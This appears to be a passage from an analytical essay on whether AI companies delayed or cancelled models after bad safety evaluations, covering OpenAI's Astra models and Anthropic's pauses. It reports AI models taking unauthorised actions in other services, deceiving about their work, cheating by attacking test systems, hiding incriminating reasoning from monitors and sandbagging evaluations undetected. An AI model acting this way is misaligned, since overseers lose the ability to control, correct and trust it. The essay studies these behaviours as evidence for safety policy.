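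Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer for a similar reason, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

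OpenAI's second reason was a test result. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI then spent several weeks checking the first result. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system.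 It built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer once the browser opened a certain file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI responded to the suspicion about leaked answers by writing a harder test, and it accepted the alarming result. It could have used the suspicion as an excuse to dismiss the perfect score.

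Some of OpenAI's precautions followed directly from that answer. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had begun monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to all work with the model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

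OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and account checks provide further protection when the model doesn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have recognised the trap.

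The evidence from these events is mixed on the four conditions for crediting an evaluation with a halt. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release Astra but held the model back until its safeguards had changed. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration of its plan to delay, which supports the fact of the delay but not the reason for it. In the days before the announcement, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so part of the slowdown came before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Because OpenAI had not announced a launch date, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 27 days between August 7 and September 3 was delay.

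OpenAI released Astra despite one bad result. The company relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI argued in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these findings came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI still released the model with its most dangerous hacking abilities to date while one of the main ways of monitoring it was getting weaker.

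Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and could have announced it at a developer conference on September 29.

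Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which Gangwar (2026) summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model did not follow its instructions closely enough. It took actions in other companies' tools and services that went beyond its task, without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and had not done.

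These were alignment tests, which examined what GPT-6.1 Astra did with its abilities, whereas the August tests had measured how capable its predecessor was. OpenAI cancelled a model that behaved badly, but a month earlier it had added safeguards and released one that had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. No company has publicly cancelled a model only because a dangerous-capability evaluation found it too capable.

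We would expect this from the safety frameworks, which mostly call for extra protection when a model has dangerous abilities. Customers' preferences also play a part, since many of them value a model more if it finds software flaws well and less if it misreports its own work and goes beyond its task. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were faults in the product as well as dangers to the public, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it had cared only about sales.

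Still, the contrast with GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that the results mattered. OpenAI had called that model its most aligned to date, especially at staying within its authorised scope, and released it. Within a month, its successor did worse on the same qualities, and OpenAI cancelled it, although it was reportedly much better at working without human help. OpenAI then released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, rather than waiting a few weeks and releasing the cancelled one under a new policy.

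The case fails one of the four conditions. OpenAI has published neither the scores nor the standard the model missed, and the explanation came from its own staff. No outside evaluator has said it saw the results.

British scientists who commented the next day welcomed the decision but focused on that gap. The Science Media Centre collected their responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when tests fell short, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. Barez also warned OpenAI against training the next model to do better on the tests that had exposed the problem, because that might leave the cause untouched. The company would need evidence that the improvement held in other situations.

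Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical. "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," said Newman-Griffis, who called for governments to write and enforce rules.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the decision, but it also shows how low a standard OpenAI had met. Baronchelli noted that nobody could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. He added that tests of a single agent may miss what happens when many work together, as OpenAI's agents had done against Hugging Face.

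### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Anthropic announced in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development that it had postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei allowed six more weeks to improve the classifiers and said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

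Anthropic said that the classifiers around the new models were not ready. It did not say that the models had crossed a threshold it could not manage, and their abilities matter here only indirectly, because a more capable model needs better classifiers.

Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This restriction has had less attention than the postponed launch, but it may be more important, because the summer's incidents all began inside companies' own systems or tests. It also presumably slows the work of researchers who cannot use the best model, which customers never see.

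The delay had not ended by early December, so nobody can yet check whether Anthropic will release the same models with better classifiers or with the old classifiers and a new explanation. The evidence that the classifiers caused the delay comes from Amodei. METR's staff, who work inside Anthropic, could examine the test results, and a statement from them would considerably strengthen the case.

### Other reasons to hold a model back

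Commercial timing could explain both autumn decisions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic announced its delay 21 days after launching Mythos 5.2. A company loses less by holding back a model when it has just started selling a good one. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because both companies launch models so often that almost any decision would come a few weeks after a launch. OpenAI had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Waiting is also risky when a rival has a new model, as OpenAI did in November.

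A shortage of computing power is harder for outsiders to rule out, since companies do not publish how much they have free. It could explain a restricted launch like that of Mythos Preview, but it is a poor explanation for the training pauses, which delayed expensive plans, or for OpenAI's decision to use more computing power to monitor Astra.

Amodei was open about Anthropic wanting an audience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the laws he was proposing. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. OpenAI's announcement also brought it praise, along with headlines about a model that lied and cheated. A company interested only in its image could have avoided those headlines by blaming an engineering problem. A halt is still a halt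 if the company wanted praise for it, but that motive matters for predicting what the company will do when nobody is watching.

Political pressure was also strong. OpenAI announced its August slowdown in the week that the Trump administration briefed companies on its framework for reviewing models, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before signing the White House Accord. The September date has a simpler explanation, because the conference was on the same day as the signing and OpenAI had to decide by then what to announce. But after the order against Anthropic in June, any American developer could expect trouble if it released a model that then misbehaved. Fear of the government and a bad test result may have worked together, since OpenAI would have learned from the test what the government might soon find out.

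Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. An outsider who sees only the decision cannot always tell which of these happened. The paired cases help because some of the other possible causes are the same in both halves of a pair. Computing power and politics cannot easily explain why Opus 4 got protections that Sonnet 4 did not. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra is less informative, since a month had passed and the politics had changed.

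### The decisions nobody outside hears about

Known cases cannot show how often bad results change a release, because nobody has published a full record of release decisions and the test results that came before them.

Known cases alone can't show how often bad results change companies' plans. Suppose outsiders know of ten bad results, companies changed their plans after six of them, and there were twenty more bad results that no outsider heard about. If the companies went ahead unchanged in all twenty, bad results changed plans in 6 of 30 cases, or 20%. If they quietly fixed or dropped the model every time, the figure is 26 of 30, or about 87%.

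Even the true share of releases changed after bad results would need to be compared with the share changed after good results. Companies also delay models that pass their tests, because the product is unfinished or the computers are in use. If plans changed for 20% of models in both groups, that would mean the evaluations made no difference. A long list of delays therefore does little, on its own, to refute the ritual hypothesis.

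A company may keep quiet even about a model it dropped for good reasons, because rivals would learn from an announcement what it was working on. Companies also normally publish system cards only when they release a model. For example, a second, unreleased OpenAI model played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated it without publicly naming it, according to Fortune (2026). The public would probably not know about the model if it had never left its test environment.

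Medicine used to have the same problem with drug trials whose results companies left unpublished. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse papers on trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, so people could see which registered trials had gone unpublished. A similar register for AI would list each large model when its training began, and later record whether the company released, changed or abandoned it and which test results the company had at the time. Companies could keep entries confidential for a while to protect their plans, if an outside body held a copy.
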